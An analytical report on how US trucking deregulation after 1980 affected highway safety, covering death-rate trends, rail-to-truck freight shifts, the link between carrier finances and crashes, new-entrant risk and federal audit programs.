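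Trucks look worse when judged by total harm. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Yearly snapshot* (2026) reports that all road deaths per vehicle mile fell by 64 percent between 1975 and 2024. The 2024 rate was 1.19 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Deaths in truck and bus crashes, divided by the same total mileage, fell by only 47 percent between 1975 and 2022. These figures imply that truck crashes accounted for about 10 percent of road deaths in 1975 and 14 percent in 2024.

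This is consistent with Savage's findings. Trucking became much safer per mile, but trucks also drove many more miles. Truck mileage grew 2.7 times between 1975 and 2006, before the new method inflated the figures, while total traffic had grown only about 2.5 times by 2024.

Lower freight prices may have caused some of that growth, but the mileage figures show no surge after 1980. Truck miles grew by 7.6 percent a year from 1975 to 1979 and by only 2.7 percent a year over the next ten years. Recessions distort the growth rates for both periods, and more direct routes would also have held mileage down.

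### The move to interstate highways

According to Moses and Savage, deregulation itself made trucking safer in one way, by shifting some driving onto interstate highways, which have lower accident rates than any other roads. Carriers made this shift once the ICC stopped dictating routes through gateway cities. Interstates separate opposing traffic, which helps prevent head-on collisions. Even in 2024, these collisions accounted for almost a third of car occupant deaths in two-vehicle crashes with trucks.

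Moses and Savage do not say how many miles moved, but other figures they quote allow a rough calculation of what it would have been worth. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute reported in 1987 that rural roads other than interstates had 37 percent of truck travel and 54 percent of the deaths. All other roads had 63 percent of the travel and 46 percent of the deaths. If the average death rate per truck mile is 1, then:

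- rural non-interstate roads: 54/37 = 1.46
- all other roads: 46/63 = 0.73

A mile on the first kind of road was twice as deadly as a mile on the second, so moving 1 percent of all truck travel from the first to the second would have reduced deaths by about 0.73 percent (1.46 minus 0.73). For such a shift to explain the whole 15 percent fall in Schweitzer's fatal accident rate, carriers would have had to move about a fifth of all truck travel. That seems far too much, since the ICC had restricted only some of the trucks on the road.

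The calculation probably understates the benefit of each mile shifted to interstates, because "all other roads" includes city streets as well as interstates. It also assumes that a truck brings an average level of risk to its new road. Even so, the shift looks like a real gain that explains only part of the improvement. Carriers could make this gain only once, so after they had chosen the best roads, it could not keep lowering their crash rate.

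### Estimates of the law's effect

A few economists have tried to separate the law's effect from other influences. Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, argue that earlier work had looked only at whether lower prices made carriers invest less in safety. A model with only that effect can hardly show anything except harm. They added the end of route restrictions, which should reduce crashes, and the change in each carrier's total mileage, which could rise or fall because direct routes shorten trips but open markets let a carrier take on more of them.

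Traynor and McCarthy estimated this model with accident data and concluded that deregulation did not make the highways less safe and may have made them safer. Their result combines three effects, so carriers could have spent less on safety, as critics feared, while better routes made up for it.

Traynor's doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety*, found that the law made trucks safer relative to other vehicles. Comparing trucks with other vehicles removes the effect of better roads and less drunk driving if they helped both groups equally. For example, if the truck crash rate falls by 30 percent and the rate for other vehicles falls by 20 percent, trucks have 0.70/0.80, or 87.5 percent, of their earlier relative risk, which leaves a 12.5 percent improvement to explain. The comparison does not remove the effect of changes specific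 to trucks, such as the safety laws of the 1980s, unless the model accounts for them separately.

Alexander was not satisfied with the existing evidence. A study by Moore had shown that accident, injury and death rates fell after 1980 even as truck mileage grew, but it only compared rates over time and could not show what caused the fall. Alexander describes Traynor's finding as one about California, which may not apply to the whole country. He therefore analyzed nationwide state data, with accidents, deaths and injuries as separate outcomes. Pooling the data let him control for lasting differences between states. He also saw a need to control for speed enforcement and vehicle inspections, since drivers under pressure might drive faster and longer.

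This design has better controls than a national trend line, but even with more state data it would still have to rely on changes over time. Congress deregulated interstate trucking in every state on the same day, so there was no group of states still under ICC control to use as a comparison.

Alexander also argues that competition might improve safety. Employers normally have to pay more for dangerous work, so when drivers' wages fell after 1980, a company could have compensated by offering better training or safer equipment. It would also have had reason to train the many new drivers it was hiring. This argument holds only if drivers had other jobs they could take. Drivers with no better choice might have had to accept both lower pay and more risk.

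Some evidence from individual companies points the other way. Researchers at the 1987 conference found some of the links critics had predicted between deregulation and factors such as vehicle maintenance and compliance with the rules on driver qualifications and hours. Moses and Savage report that some of these effects were quite small and explained only a small share of all accidents. Both findings can be true, because the national rate depends little on any one failing by carriers. Some carriers probably did become less safe while trucking as a whole became safer. A later review by Rune Elvik pools estimates from studies of deregulation in several kinds of transport.

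### Freight that moved from rail to truck

These studies are all about whether trucks became more dangerous. Deregulation could also have increased deaths by shifting freight from railroads to trucks. Savage attributes an average of 4,911 deaths a year to trucking in 1990–95 and 1,219 to railroads, even though railroads carry much of the country's freight (about 40 percent of intercity ton-miles by 2003).

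Boyer's estimate of 30 to 230 extra deaths a year equals 0.5 to 4 percent of the deaths in truck crashes in the mid-1980s. Savage calls mode-shift effects of this size huge compared with the safety effects within each industry. He is comparing them with the effects that deregulation caused, not with the whole fall in the truck death rate, which was many times larger than the mode-shift effects. Traynor and McCarthy's result suggests that deregulation's effect on safety within trucking was small or even favorable.

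A 4 percent improvement in truck safety would offset even the top of Boyer's range. Based on the Michigan figures, carriers could have achieved that by moving 5 or 6 percent of truck travel to safer roads. Whether the 1980 laws increased or reduced deaths overall may therefore depend on two fairly small quantities that nobody has measured well.

To estimate deaths from a shift like this, a researcher multiplies the freight that changed mode by the difference in deaths per ton-mile between trucks and trains. Using average death rates can make the estimate too low or too high. About 95 percent of the people who died in railroad accidents in 1990–95 were trespassers or motorists at crossings. A train that loses three cars of freight to trucks still runs, and it is about as dangerous to those people as before. The switch therefore adds truck deaths without preventing many railroad deaths, and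 average rates understate the increase. They can also overstate it, because freight that could have gone by train often travels long distances, mostly on interstates, where trucks are safer than average.

In a recent estimate, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Railway Safety Act would shift freight from safer rails* puts trucking at 2.16 more deaths per billion ton-miles than rail. The institute used this number to argue against a rail safety bill, so it had an interest in a high estimate. At that rate, Boyer's range corresponds to a shift of about 14 billion to 106 billion ton-miles a year. In the 1980s, a smaller shift would have produced the same number of deaths because trucks had a much higher death rate per mile.

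It is even harder to know how much freight moved from rail to trucks because of deregulation. Congress deregulated both industries in the same year, so truckers could undercut the railroads, but the railroads could also cut their own prices. The railroads had already been losing traffic for decades under regulation. An analyst will attribute many more deaths to deregulation by assuming that the railroads would otherwise have kept their 1980 freight than by assuming that they would have continued to decline. Under the second assumption, the analyst may even find that the Staggers Act saved lives by keeping freight off the roads.

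Later data somewhat favor the second view. The railroads' share of intercity ton-miles had fallen to 37 percent by 1975 and was about 40 percent in 2003, according to Savage, which suggests that the decline had stopped and perhaps reversed. The two figures come from different sources, so the three-point difference is only weak evidence of a reversal.

The recovery in the railroads' share also doesn't prove Boyer wrong, because coal could have raised that share while manufactured goods, the freight that trucks compete for, kept moving to the highways. Coal made up almost half of the railroads' traffic in 2003, and few shippers would send it a thousand miles by truck. But Boyer wrote in the 1980s, when the railroads had only begun to use their new freedom, so it is safer to read his range as a plausible yearly toll for that decade than to add it up over the four decades since.

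## Do trucking companies in financial trouble crash more often?

Trucking companies that lose money seem to crash more often than moderately profitable ones, but the link is weaker and less consistent than critics of deregulation expected. In the most detailed early data, carriers that were losing money had about a quarter more accidents per mile than the average carrier. However, carriers close to bankruptcy had accident rates no higher than average, and very profitable carriers had higher rates than moderately profitable ones. Later researchers have disagreed about whether a dependable link exists.

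Most studies compare carriers' financial accounts with their safety records, often from a year or two later. Their results differ partly because "financial trouble" can mean low profits, heavy debt, a shortage of cash or worsening finances. Some also measure safety by crashes, and others by spending or violations.

### Safety spending and returns on investment

At the 1987 Northwestern conference, Garland Chow reported that carriers close to bankruptcy spent relatively less on safety. This fits the theory that a firm with little left to lose takes less care. But as Moses and Savage point out, it does not show that these carriers had more accidents. A manager short of money may first cut the programs that prevented the fewest crashes.

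Later that year, Bruning looked at accidents directly. He found that a 10 percent improvement in a carrier's return on investment (its profit as a percentage of the money invested in it) went with a 3 percent lower accident rate. The result was statistically significant, so chance alone would rarely produce it. Moses and Savage warn that the work has "some statistical deficiencies" but don't specify them.

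### The test on 537 carriers

In 1989 a House committee asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, whether economic conditions could give early warning of unsafe trucking. GAO (1991) matched the detailed accounts that carriers with revenue of at least $1 million a year had to file with the ICC to the Department of Transportation's safety audits. The audits, which ended in 1986, recorded a carrier's accidents and mileage over the previous year. The matched records covered 537 carriers, with accounts for 1981–83 and accident figures for about two years later.

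For each financial ratio, GAO ranked the carriers from weakest to strongest and split them into five groups with roughly equal numbers of carriers. It then divided each group's total accidents by its total mileage. The table gives the results in accidents per million miles. The average for all the carriers was about 1.13.

| Measure of financial strength | Weakest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Strongest fifth |
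|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 1.44 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Operating ratio | 1.38 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Net profit margin | 1.28 | 1.37 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Long-term debt compared with equity | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| Cash flow compared with short-term debts | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| Bankruptcy score | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

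Carriers that had lost 0.3 percent or more on their owners' equity had an accident rate 27 percent above the average. Carriers that spent more on operations than they took in (an operating ratio above 100) had a rate 22 percent above the average. Moderately profitable carriers had the fewest accidents, and the rate rose again among the most profitable. GAO suggested that a carrier may neglect safety because it is short of money or time. A busy carrier loses more revenue when a truck is in the workshop.

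GAO concluded that five of seven financial ratios fit its theory that financially weak carriers become less safe. That count overstates the support. GAO had calculated thirteen ratios and concentrated on the seven with the simplest patterns. The five that fit all measure profitability, so they largely repeat a single result.

The other measures provide little support for the theory. If limited liability were the main problem, carriers with more debt should have crashed more, because their owners had less of their own money at stake. Carriers with no long-term debt did have a very low accident rate, but among those with debt, the ones that owed the least had the most accidents. Carriers with plenty of cash to cover their short-term debts also crashed more than those with little.

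The bankruptcy score, which Chow helped develop, is the most direct test of his idea. It combines five ratios to predict which trucking companies will fail. The fifth of carriers most likely to fail had 1.08 accidents per million miles, and the fifth least likely had 1.09. GAO put this result in an appendix and noted that some single ratios were better than the score at separating safe carriers from unsafe ones. If both results are right, a carrier's recent losses matter more than how close it is to bankruptcy. That would make a shortage of money for repairs, or bad management, a more likely explanation than owners no longer caring about victims' claims.

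It is hard to say how much of the pattern is real. GAO ran no significance tests on these groups because its carriers were not a random sample. The loss-making group had 2,110 accidents, far too many for a few unlucky crashes to explain its high rate. But the largest carriers, about a third of the total, drove about four fifths of the miles, so a few companies could have changed a group's rate. Among the groups based on net profit margin, the middle one drove 2.8 billion miles, more than twice as many as either neighboring group, and had the lowest accident rate. One or two very large, very safe carriers could account for much of that difference.

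The Department of Transportation disputed the findings in its comments on a draft. It considered the profit measures ambiguous, because very profitable carriers also had higher accident rates, and it thought the results for cash and debt were contrary to common sense. It also distrusted the accounts, since a family firm may pay out its profits as salaries and a company can sell assets just before the year ends to show more cash. Such errors usually make a real link harder to detect, so they are a better reason to doubt the results that showed no link than the results that showed one.

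GAO replied that an early-warning measure needs only to predict accidents, not cause them. Prediction is enough for an inspector deciding which company to visit, but it does not show how deregulation affected safety, because lower profits would raise the crash rate only if they caused crashes.

The Department recommended a different design, which Blevins and Chow (1988) had used in *Truck Safety and Financial Distress*. They compared general freight carriers that had gone bankrupt since 1981 with highly successful ones on safety spending, compliance with federal rules and accident rates. This design includes failed firms but leaves out carriers between these extremes, so it could not show the rise among very profitable carriers that GAO found.

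### Before and after 1980

GAO had no figures from before deregulation, so it could not tell whether finances mattered more afterward. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates in the United States* (1992), compares 1975–76 with 1985–86. It uses regression to estimate how closely a carrier's economic condition was associated with its preventable accidents, those the driver could reasonably have avoided, in each period.

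In the thesis, the link between weak finances and accidents grew stronger after 1980 at union firms and at firms that used owner-operators, and weaker at non-union firms. This contradicts the idea the thesis starts from, that competition would push financially weak carriers into dangerous ways of saving money unless a union contract stopped managers from changing the work rules. If that were right, the link should have been weakest at union firms and changed least there.

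The result for union firms supports the critics of deregulation, but the result for non-union firms counts against their argument, because non-union managers had the most freedom to cut corners. Perhaps union carriers came under the greatest pressure because their labor cost more, while non-union carriers could cut wages before they cut maintenance. Many of the weakest union firms of 1975 had also gone out of business by 1985, so the comparison between the two periods is between different sets of firms.

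The link between finances and accidents can also grow stronger while accident rates fall. Suppose that financially weak carriers had 1.5 preventable accidents per million miles in 1975 and strong ones had 1.3, and that ten years later the rates were 1.3 and 0.9. The gap between them would have doubled, but both kinds of carrier would have become safer.

*A New Look at the Longitudinal Relationship Between Motor Carrier Financial Performance* (Miller and Saldanha, 2016) reports that Hunter and Mangum (1995) found higher rates of preventable accidents in 1986 among carriers whose revenue per mile had risen between 1985 and 1986. Critics of deregulation had feared that falling prices would make trucking less safe, and under that theory rising revenue should have gone with fewer accidents.

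Revenue per mile is a poor measure of financial health, though. It rises if a carrier moves into short trips in city traffic, which pay more per mile but make collisions more likely. It also rises in a busy market, when a carrier may be short of time. In GAO's figures, accident rates vary erratically with revenue per mile. Carriers that earned up to a dollar a mile had 1.45 accidents per million miles, those in the next higher revenue group had 1.04, and those in the group above that had 1.32.

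### Later studies with larger samples

Later researchers could use SafeStat, a federal system that rated carriers on crashes, roadside inspections and other safety records. FMCSA published a report in which business school researchers matched about 700 carriers in SafeStat with the annual reports that the American Trucking Associations collected. They set out to control for size, average load and length of haul together, which GAO had examined only one at a time.

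Studies from this period disagree. Corsi (2004) found no significant association between carriers' financial ratios and the safety measures that FMCSA tracks. But *The Relationship between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance* (Britto, Corsi and Grimm, 2010) used the same kinds of financial and safety records for 657 carriers and found that those in a stronger financial position had better safety results in a later year. Since the two studies share an author and use the same kinds of data, their results probably differ because of the years, ratios and statistical models they used. A large effect would be less sensitive to such choices.

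Miller and Saldanha list *The Effects of Trucking Firm Financial Performance on Driver Safety* (Rodriguez, Rocha and Belzer, 2004) as another study without a significant result, but the study's own summary is more favorable to the theory. It reports that small firms with more cash and other liquid assets had better safety records. GAO had found the reverse among mostly larger carriers. Both findings could be right if large carriers can borrow to fix their brakes but small ones have to wait until a customer pays.

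Even the studies that found a link explain little of the difference in safety between carriers. Miller and Saldanha note that Corsi and colleagues' 1988 models accounted for less than 8 percent of the variation in accidents. Britto and colleagues' models accounted for less than 15 percent of the variation in safety rankings. An inspector who knew only a carrier's finances would therefore often misjudge its safety.

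The low percentages do not prove that the effect is small, because much of the variation in accidents is luck, which no financial measure could predict. A carrier that drives a million miles a year at the average accident rate in GAO's sample should have about 1.1 accidents. By chance alone, it would have none in about one year out of three and three or more in about one year out of ten.

Miller and Saldanha thought that earlier researchers had missed part of the effect by looking only at a carrier's current financial position. They expected the direction of change to affect safety separately from the current level. For example, two carriers may both earn a 4 percent return when one earned 8 percent the year before and the other earned nothing. They drew on strain theory, which criminologists use to explain why people under pressure break rules. Managers whose profits are shrinking may put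 off maintenance or accept loads that a driver cannot deliver on time without speeding.

Following publicly traded carriers over several years made it possible to separate lasting differences between carriers from changes within a single carrier. If well-run companies are always both profitable and safe, comparing companies will show a link between profits and safety even if profits have no effect on safety. But lasting differences in management cannot explain why one company's safety record gets worse in the years after its profits fall.

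They found that the level of a carrier's financial performance and the change in it each had an independent effect, though on different measures of safety. They also reported a stronger link between finances and safety than earlier studies had. This is probably the best evidence that a carrier's finances affect its safety. However, publicly traded companies are among the largest in trucking, and many of the firms that people worried about in 1980 were very different from them.

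Soro, Haworth and colleagues (2023) surveyed 69 Australian trucking organizations for *An examination of the relationship between financial performance and safety factors*. Those in good financial condition were more likely to employ skilled drivers and to buy new trucks or trucks with plenty of safety equipment. The survey did not measure crashes, so like Chow's study it covers only the link between finances and safety practices.

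Ryley, Conner and Belzer's 2026 study of more than 40,000 carriers found that the link between higher driver pay and fewer crashes weakened when carriers faced greater cost pressure, according to *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* (2026), a summary from Bowling Green State University, where Ryley teaches. This suggests that financial pressure can undo some of the benefit of good employment practices. But they measured pay from regional earnings data, and their result does not show whether firms that were losing money crashed more often.

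### Why the results differ

Carriers in financial trouble differ from other carriers in ways that also affect their crash rates. In GAO's sample, carriers that hauled full truckloads of general freight had 1.28 accidents per million miles, while those that combined smaller shipments had 1.02. The smallest carriers had a rate of 1.37 and the largest had 1.11. More recently, FreightWaves' *FMCSA crash data highlights growing safety concerns* (2025) reports that midsize fleets have far more crashes per driver than large ones.

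The gap is even larger between carriers that obtain trucks and drivers in different ways. Carriers that spent more than half their revenue on hired transport, often from owner-operators, had a rate of 1.38, compared with 0.97 for those that spent between 10 and 50 percent. If loss-making carriers crashed more only because they hired more outside trucks, their rate could not exceed 1.38, even if all of them spent more than half their revenue on hired transport. Their actual rate, based on return on equity, was 1.44. Hired transport therefore cannot by itself explain all of their higher rate, although several traits together might.

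The type of freight can also link a company's finances to its safety. The Australian companies in good financial condition were more likely to carry livestock, refrigerated goods or dangerous freight. These loads need careful handling, and customers may pay well for it. In that case the freight would explain both the profits and the care, and giving a company more money would not make it safer.

Crashes may also cause the financial trouble. Suppose a typical carrier spends $4 of every $100 in revenue on crashes and insurance (an invented figure) and keeps $3.60, as the largest firms did in 1985. A carrier with 30 percent more crashes would pay another $1.20 and keep $2.40. Its margin would be a third lower even if it hadn't cut its safety spending.

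*The 12 Traits of Highly Profitable Trucking Companies*, by the accounting and advisory firm KSM, reports that the carriers in the best 25% for operating ratio were, with very few exceptions, also in the best 25% for insurance cost per mile and for federal safety scores. KSM takes this as a sign that investing in safety pays, but it could also mean that profitable carriers can afford to spend more on safety. Insurance is also one of the expenses in the operating ratio, so cheaper insurance automatically improves the ratio.

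GAO's two-year gap between the financial data and the accidents only partly solves this problem, because a carrier with bad drivers in 1982 probably still had some of them in 1984. Miller and Saldanha followed the same carriers through good and bad years, which deals better with lasting faults like this.

Failed companies are missing from much of the data, which could hide a real effect. GAO's main comparison included only carriers that had filed accounts and were still operating when the auditors came about two years later. The carriers in the worst trouble often closed before then.

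Losing failed carriers from the sample can distort the results if careless carriers are more likely to close. Suppose 100 financially weak carriers drive equal mileage. Half are careful and have 0.8 accidents per million miles, and half are careless and have 1.6, so their combined rate is 1.2. If 10 of the careful carriers and 30 of the careless ones fail before anyone measures their safety, the remaining 60 have a rate of 1.07. Financially strong carriers can survive their crashes, so the careless ones stay in the sample. This would make weak carriers look safer than they were, and it might explain part of the higher accident rate among the most profitable carriers.

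A study that starts with companies that failed avoids this problem, and many have failed recently. Donoghue (2025), in *Experts weigh in on distress, bankruptcies in trucking*, counted more than 30 trucking companies that had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy between the start of the second quarter and September 2025. Researchers could compare the crash records of such companies in their last years with those of similar carriers that stayed solvent.

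A trucking company's accounts can miss financial trouble that falls on its drivers. Some carriers lease trucks to drivers who hope to own them eventually. The Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* describes a congressional task force's concern that a driver under financial stress in such a deal may put off repairs or make poor decisions. The carrier could still report good profits, so a study of company accounts would record that driver's crash as one at a financially healthy firm.

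Finally, violations are an imperfect measure of crash risk. A carrier that is short of money may run trucks with worn tires and broken lights, which inspectors will find. Worn tires can cause a crash, but a missing clearance light rarely does. Inspectors may also stop carriers with bad records more often, which gives them more chances to find violations. Studies that use safety rankings may therefore find a stronger or weaker link with financial trouble than studies that count accidents, even for the same carriers.

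### What a halving of returns would do

Bruning's figure gives the clearest estimate of how a fall in profits might affect one carrier's safety. It is based on a 10 percent improvement in returns, so applying it to a halving of returns requires an assumption about the shape of the relationship between returns and safety. The calculation here treats the 10 percent as a relative change, such as a rise in the return from 5.0 to 5.5 percent.

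The simplest assumption is a straight line, on which each 10 percent off the original return adds 3 percent to the original accident rate. A halving then adds 15 percent. The other common assumption is constant elasticity, on which the same proportional change in returns always has the same proportional effect. If R is the new return divided by the old one, the accident rate is multiplied by

R^(−0.32)

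The exponent of −0.32 comes from Bruning's figure, because 1.1 raised to that power is 0.97. A halving makes R 0.5 and raises the accident rate by 25 percent.

| Fall in return on investment | Rise in accident rate, straight line | Rise in accident rate, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| 40 percent | 12 percent | 18 percent |
| 50 percent | 15 percent | 25 percent |
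| 100 percent | 30 percent | no finite answer |

Constant elasticity does not work for the carriers that matter most here, those with little or no profit. As returns approach zero, the predicted accident rate grows without limit, and the formula gives no answer for a carrier that is losing money. The straight line gives a more believable increase of 30 percent in the accident rate for a carrier whose profits disappear, close to the 27 percent that GAO found for loss-making carriers. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because GAO compared those carriers with the average carrier, and the accident rates it found did not keep falling as profits rose.

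The national rate of fatal accidents fell by 15 percent between 1978 and 1983–85. Suppose a carrier started at the national rate and benefited from whatever made other trucks safer, but lost half its returns. If Bruning's figure also holds for fatal accidents, the carrier's rate would have ended between 2 percent below and 6 percent above its 1978 level. The halving of returns would have cancelled most or all of the improvement that the rest of the industry saw.

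If Bruning meant percentage points, the effect is much smaller. A fall in the return from 10 to 5 percent would be half of his 10-point change, so it would raise the accident rate by about 1.5 percent. Moses and Savage's wording better fits a relative change.

The estimate is more likely to overstate the effect of deregulation than to understate it. Bruning related safety to profitability, but good managers may improve both. Deregulation lowered many carriers' profits without making their managers worse, so their crash rates should have risen by less than the estimate implies. Survivor bias would make the estimate too low, but it would have to be large to cancel this out.

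### Why the national rate did not rise

Financially weak carriers can be clearly more dangerous and still have little effect on national accident figures. In GAO's data on return on equity, the loss-making carriers drove 19 percent of the miles and had 24 percent of the accidents. If they had crashed at the same rate as the other carriers, the sample's 8,751 accidents would have fallen by 564, or about 6 percent. This estimate attributes the entire difference to weak finances, so it probably overstates their effect.

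Deregulation also did not cause every carrier's losses. Moses and Savage point out that some trucking companies failed to earn a reasonable return under ICC regulation, because the agency approved price increases based on the average carrier's costs. They mention a 1970 survey that found economic pressure was leading to unsafe practices. The deep recession of the early 1980s would have hurt carriers under any system.

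GAO's figures imply that loss-making carriers had about 36 percent more accidents per mile than other carriers. If deregulation doubled their share of truck miles from 10 to 20 percent, the overall accident rate would rise by about 3.5 percent. Even if they had twice as many accidents per mile as other carriers, the rate would rise by only about 9 percent. Other improvements that cut the rate by 15 percent would more than offset either increase.

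Bruning's figure allows a harsher test. The margin of the twenty largest trucking firms shrank by 40 percent between 1980 and 1985. If every carrier's return on investment had fallen by the same proportion, the table implies 12 to 18 percent more accidents than there would otherwise have been. The fatal accident rate still fell by 15 percent, so other changes would have had to reduce it by 24 to 28 percent. That is possible, since cars became safer, drunk driving declined, routes became more direct and new truck safety laws took effect in the same years. The national record therefore shows no sign of a fairly large effect of this kind, but it cannot rule one out.

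The true nationwide effect was probably smaller. Private fleets, such as the trucks a supermarket chain uses to supply its own stores, do not lose revenue when freight prices fall. Weak carriers also tend to lose business, and when their freight moves to healthier companies, those companies drive the miles instead. The danger from a carrier in trouble may therefore be greatest in the last months before it closes.

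The total could be larger, because none of the carriers in GAO's sample had received ICC authority after 1980 and fewer than 10 percent ran 20 trucks or fewer. GAO acknowledged that it might have found bigger differences among very small and new carriers, which some researchers believed to be the most dangerous in the industry.

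## Were new trucking companies more dangerous, and did enforcement contain the risk?

New trucking companies crashed more often than slightly older ones in the mid-1980s, but they drove too few miles to raise the national crash rate by much. Congress passed three truck safety laws between 1982 and 1986, and the inspections that followed seem to have improved the worst firms that officials reached. But officials reached only a small part of the industry, and they started after most of the new firms had entered it.

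### Crash rates in the first years of business

At the 1987 Northwestern conference, Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara compared firms' accident rates by founding year. In 1985, firms founded that year had 0.246 accidents per million miles, 47 percent more than the 0.167 for firms founded in 1980–81. Moses and Savage describe this as evidence of a learning curve, with accident rates falling quickly as a firm gains experience.

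Both rates are far below the 1.13 that GAO found in its sample of carriers, so Corsi and Fanara probably counted fewer kinds of accidents. The ratio of the two groups' rates is more useful than either rate alone if new and older firms reported their accidents equally well.

The effect on the national rate depends on how far new firms drive. If first-year firms drive 5 percent of all miles and every other firm has the lower rate, the overall rate is

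0.05 × 0.246 + 0.95 × 0.167 = 0.171

This is about 2.4 percent higher than 0.167. Five percent of miles is probably too high for first-year firms. The industry had grown by about 19,000 firms since 1980. If each drove 250,000 miles a year, which is a lot for a small carrier, they would have driven less than 5 billion miles, or about 4 percent of the truck miles in 1985, and most of them were past their first year by then. More than 19,000 firms entered, because others closed, but the number would have to be much higher to change the result.

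### Did the firms learn, or did the bad ones close?

Corsi and Fanara's figures compare different firms in a single year, so they don't show whether any one firm improved. The older group could look safer because its least safe firms had already gone out of business.

An invented example shows how many closures that would take. Suppose 100 firms start in 1980 and drive equal distances. Half are careful, with 0.150 accidents per million miles, and half are careless, with 0.342, so the average is 0.246. If no firm becomes safer with experience, the average falls to 0.167 only after about 45 of the 50 careless firms close, and only if all the careful ones survive. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of United States Motor Carrier Safety Programs* (Moses and Savage, 1995) assumes that 5 percent of small trucking firms fail each year. At that rate, 23 of the 100 would close in five years. Even if all 23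 were careless, the average would fall only to 0.217, a little over a third of the way to 0.167.

Closures could explain more of the difference if the careless firms were much worse than in this example, or if new firms failed faster than 5 percent a year, as they probably did. The firms that started in 1980–81 may also have been better from the start. Some of their founders had probably waited years for permission to enter, while those who started in 1985 faced a more crowded market. Still, learning probably played some part.

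Corsi and Fanara also checked whether new firms were breaking the safety rules, and found no statistically significant link between the firms' higher accident rates and the violations most likely to cause accidents. This suggests that inexperience explains the higher rates better than the deliberate corner-cutting people feared from "fly-by-night" firms, although violations predicted crashes poorly in general.

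*The Effectiveness of Motor Carrier Safety Audits* (Moses and Savage, 1992), a larger study, found the opposite. It analyzed 13,053 firms that federal inspectors had visited between October 1986 and July 1989. Among incorporated firms, a firm twice as old as another had about 12 percent more accidents and 4 percent more deaths and injuries, after allowing for mileage, type of freight and audit results. Moses and Savage suggest that a new firm may have to be unusually careful to win customers from carriers with established reputations.

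But they measured age from the date of incorporation because they did not know when each firm had started work. A trucker who formed a company after ten years as a sole owner would count as a beginner. They left out about a third of the firms, which had never incorporated. Inspectors also took years to find many new carriers, so firms that failed quickly may never have entered the data. Corsi and Fanara's result is therefore the better guide to the first year or two. Savage (1999) wrote in *Safety Regulation* that academic work had confirmed the concern about new entrants.

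Being small was at least as clear a warning sign as being new. Savage reports 1.17 serious crashes per million miles for firms that drove less than 35,000 miles a year, and 0.63 for those that drove more than 370,000. Among carriers in the 1992 study that drove less than 50,000 miles a year, those hauling general freight had 11.2 accidents of all kinds per million miles, compared with 3.6 for the others.

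Moses and Savage think the best small firms specialize in goods whose shippers get to know them, while poor ones haul general freight for customers who may never use them again. The theory of reputation predicts this pattern. The gap in their accident rates is less reliable than it looks, because one minor accident gives a firm that drives 40,000 miles a year a rate of 25 per million miles.

### From entry control to inspection

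Federal truck safety rules date from 1940, but according to Savage the government relied heavily on the ICC's strict entry controls to put them into practice. The government at least knew about any carrier that needed the ICC's permission to operate. After 1980, thousands of firms that no safety inspector had visited entered the industry, and Congress had to build a system for finding and checking them.

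The Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982 created the Motor Carrier Safety Assistance Program, which pays 80 percent of what states spend on truck safety enforcement. State officers used the money to stop trucks at weigh stations, examine their brakes, lights and tires, and check drivers' licenses and logbooks. They could order a truck or driver off the road until a serious fault was corrected. Roadside inspections rose from 200,000 in 1984 to about 1.5 million in 1991.

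The Motor Carrier Safety Act of 1984 required the federal government to inspect every interstate carrier. The Federal Highway Administration, which then regulated truck safety, hired 150 more inspectors, doubling their number, and began the expanded program in October 1986. An inspector visited a firm's base for two or three hours and asked up to 75 yes-or-no questions about its hiring, maintenance, accident records and control of driving hours. The inspector did not examine trucks or test drivers. The firm then received a rating of satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory. A poor rating was supposed to lead to a second visit, which took about 28 staff hours and allowed inspectors to collect evidence for a fine.

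The Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1986 limited each driver to one commercial license. Until then, a trucker could hold licenses from several states, so one who lost a license in Ohio might keep driving on one from Indiana. The act also set uniform testing standards, which forced many states to make their tests harder.

The Federal Highway Administration handled truck safety alongside its many other duties until the Motor Carrier Safety Improvement Act of 1999. That law increased funding and gave the work to a separate agency within the Department of Transportation, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA).

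### What the audits measured

The audits only partly distinguished safe firms from dangerous ones. In the 1992 study, firms rated unsatisfactory had 19 percent more accidents per mile than the rest and 35 percent more deaths and injuries. But when Moses and Savage looked at individual questions, firms that did worse on a large part of the audit had fewer accidents. For example, firms that could not show they carried the minimum insurance had about 15 percent fewer.

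Inspectors offered a plausible explanation. Many small firms had sensible practices but had never heard of the required paperwork, while larger firms were familiar with the audit and could produce the right documents whether or not anyone followed them. Some consultants taught carriers how to pass the audit.

Questions about how managers dealt with drivers and crashes were more useful. The table gives the difference in total accidents between firms that answered "no" and similar firms that answered "yes".

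| Audit question | Extra accidents at firms answering "no" |
|---|---|
| Must drivers phone in daily? | 62 percent |
| Does the firm file accident reports with the government? | 48 percent |
| Does it act against drivers who have preventable accidents? | 28 percent |
| Does it have a safety director? | 20 percent |
| Does it check new drivers' backgrounds with outside sources? | 6 percent |

Savage takes these results as a sign that company culture matters more than written rules. Where managers investigate every crash, drivers know they will be questioned. The result for accident reports needs caution because a firm with no accidents has no reports to neglect. Firms that answered "no" were therefore probably more likely to have had accidents in the first place.

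Follow-up was weak. By 1990, about four years after the expanded program began, only 61 percent of the firms rated unsatisfactory had received a second visit. Truckers called the first visit the "social hour". Officials won about 500 cases a year, with an average penalty of $4,000. Penalties therefore totaled about $2 million a year, or roughly $10 for each firm in the industry.

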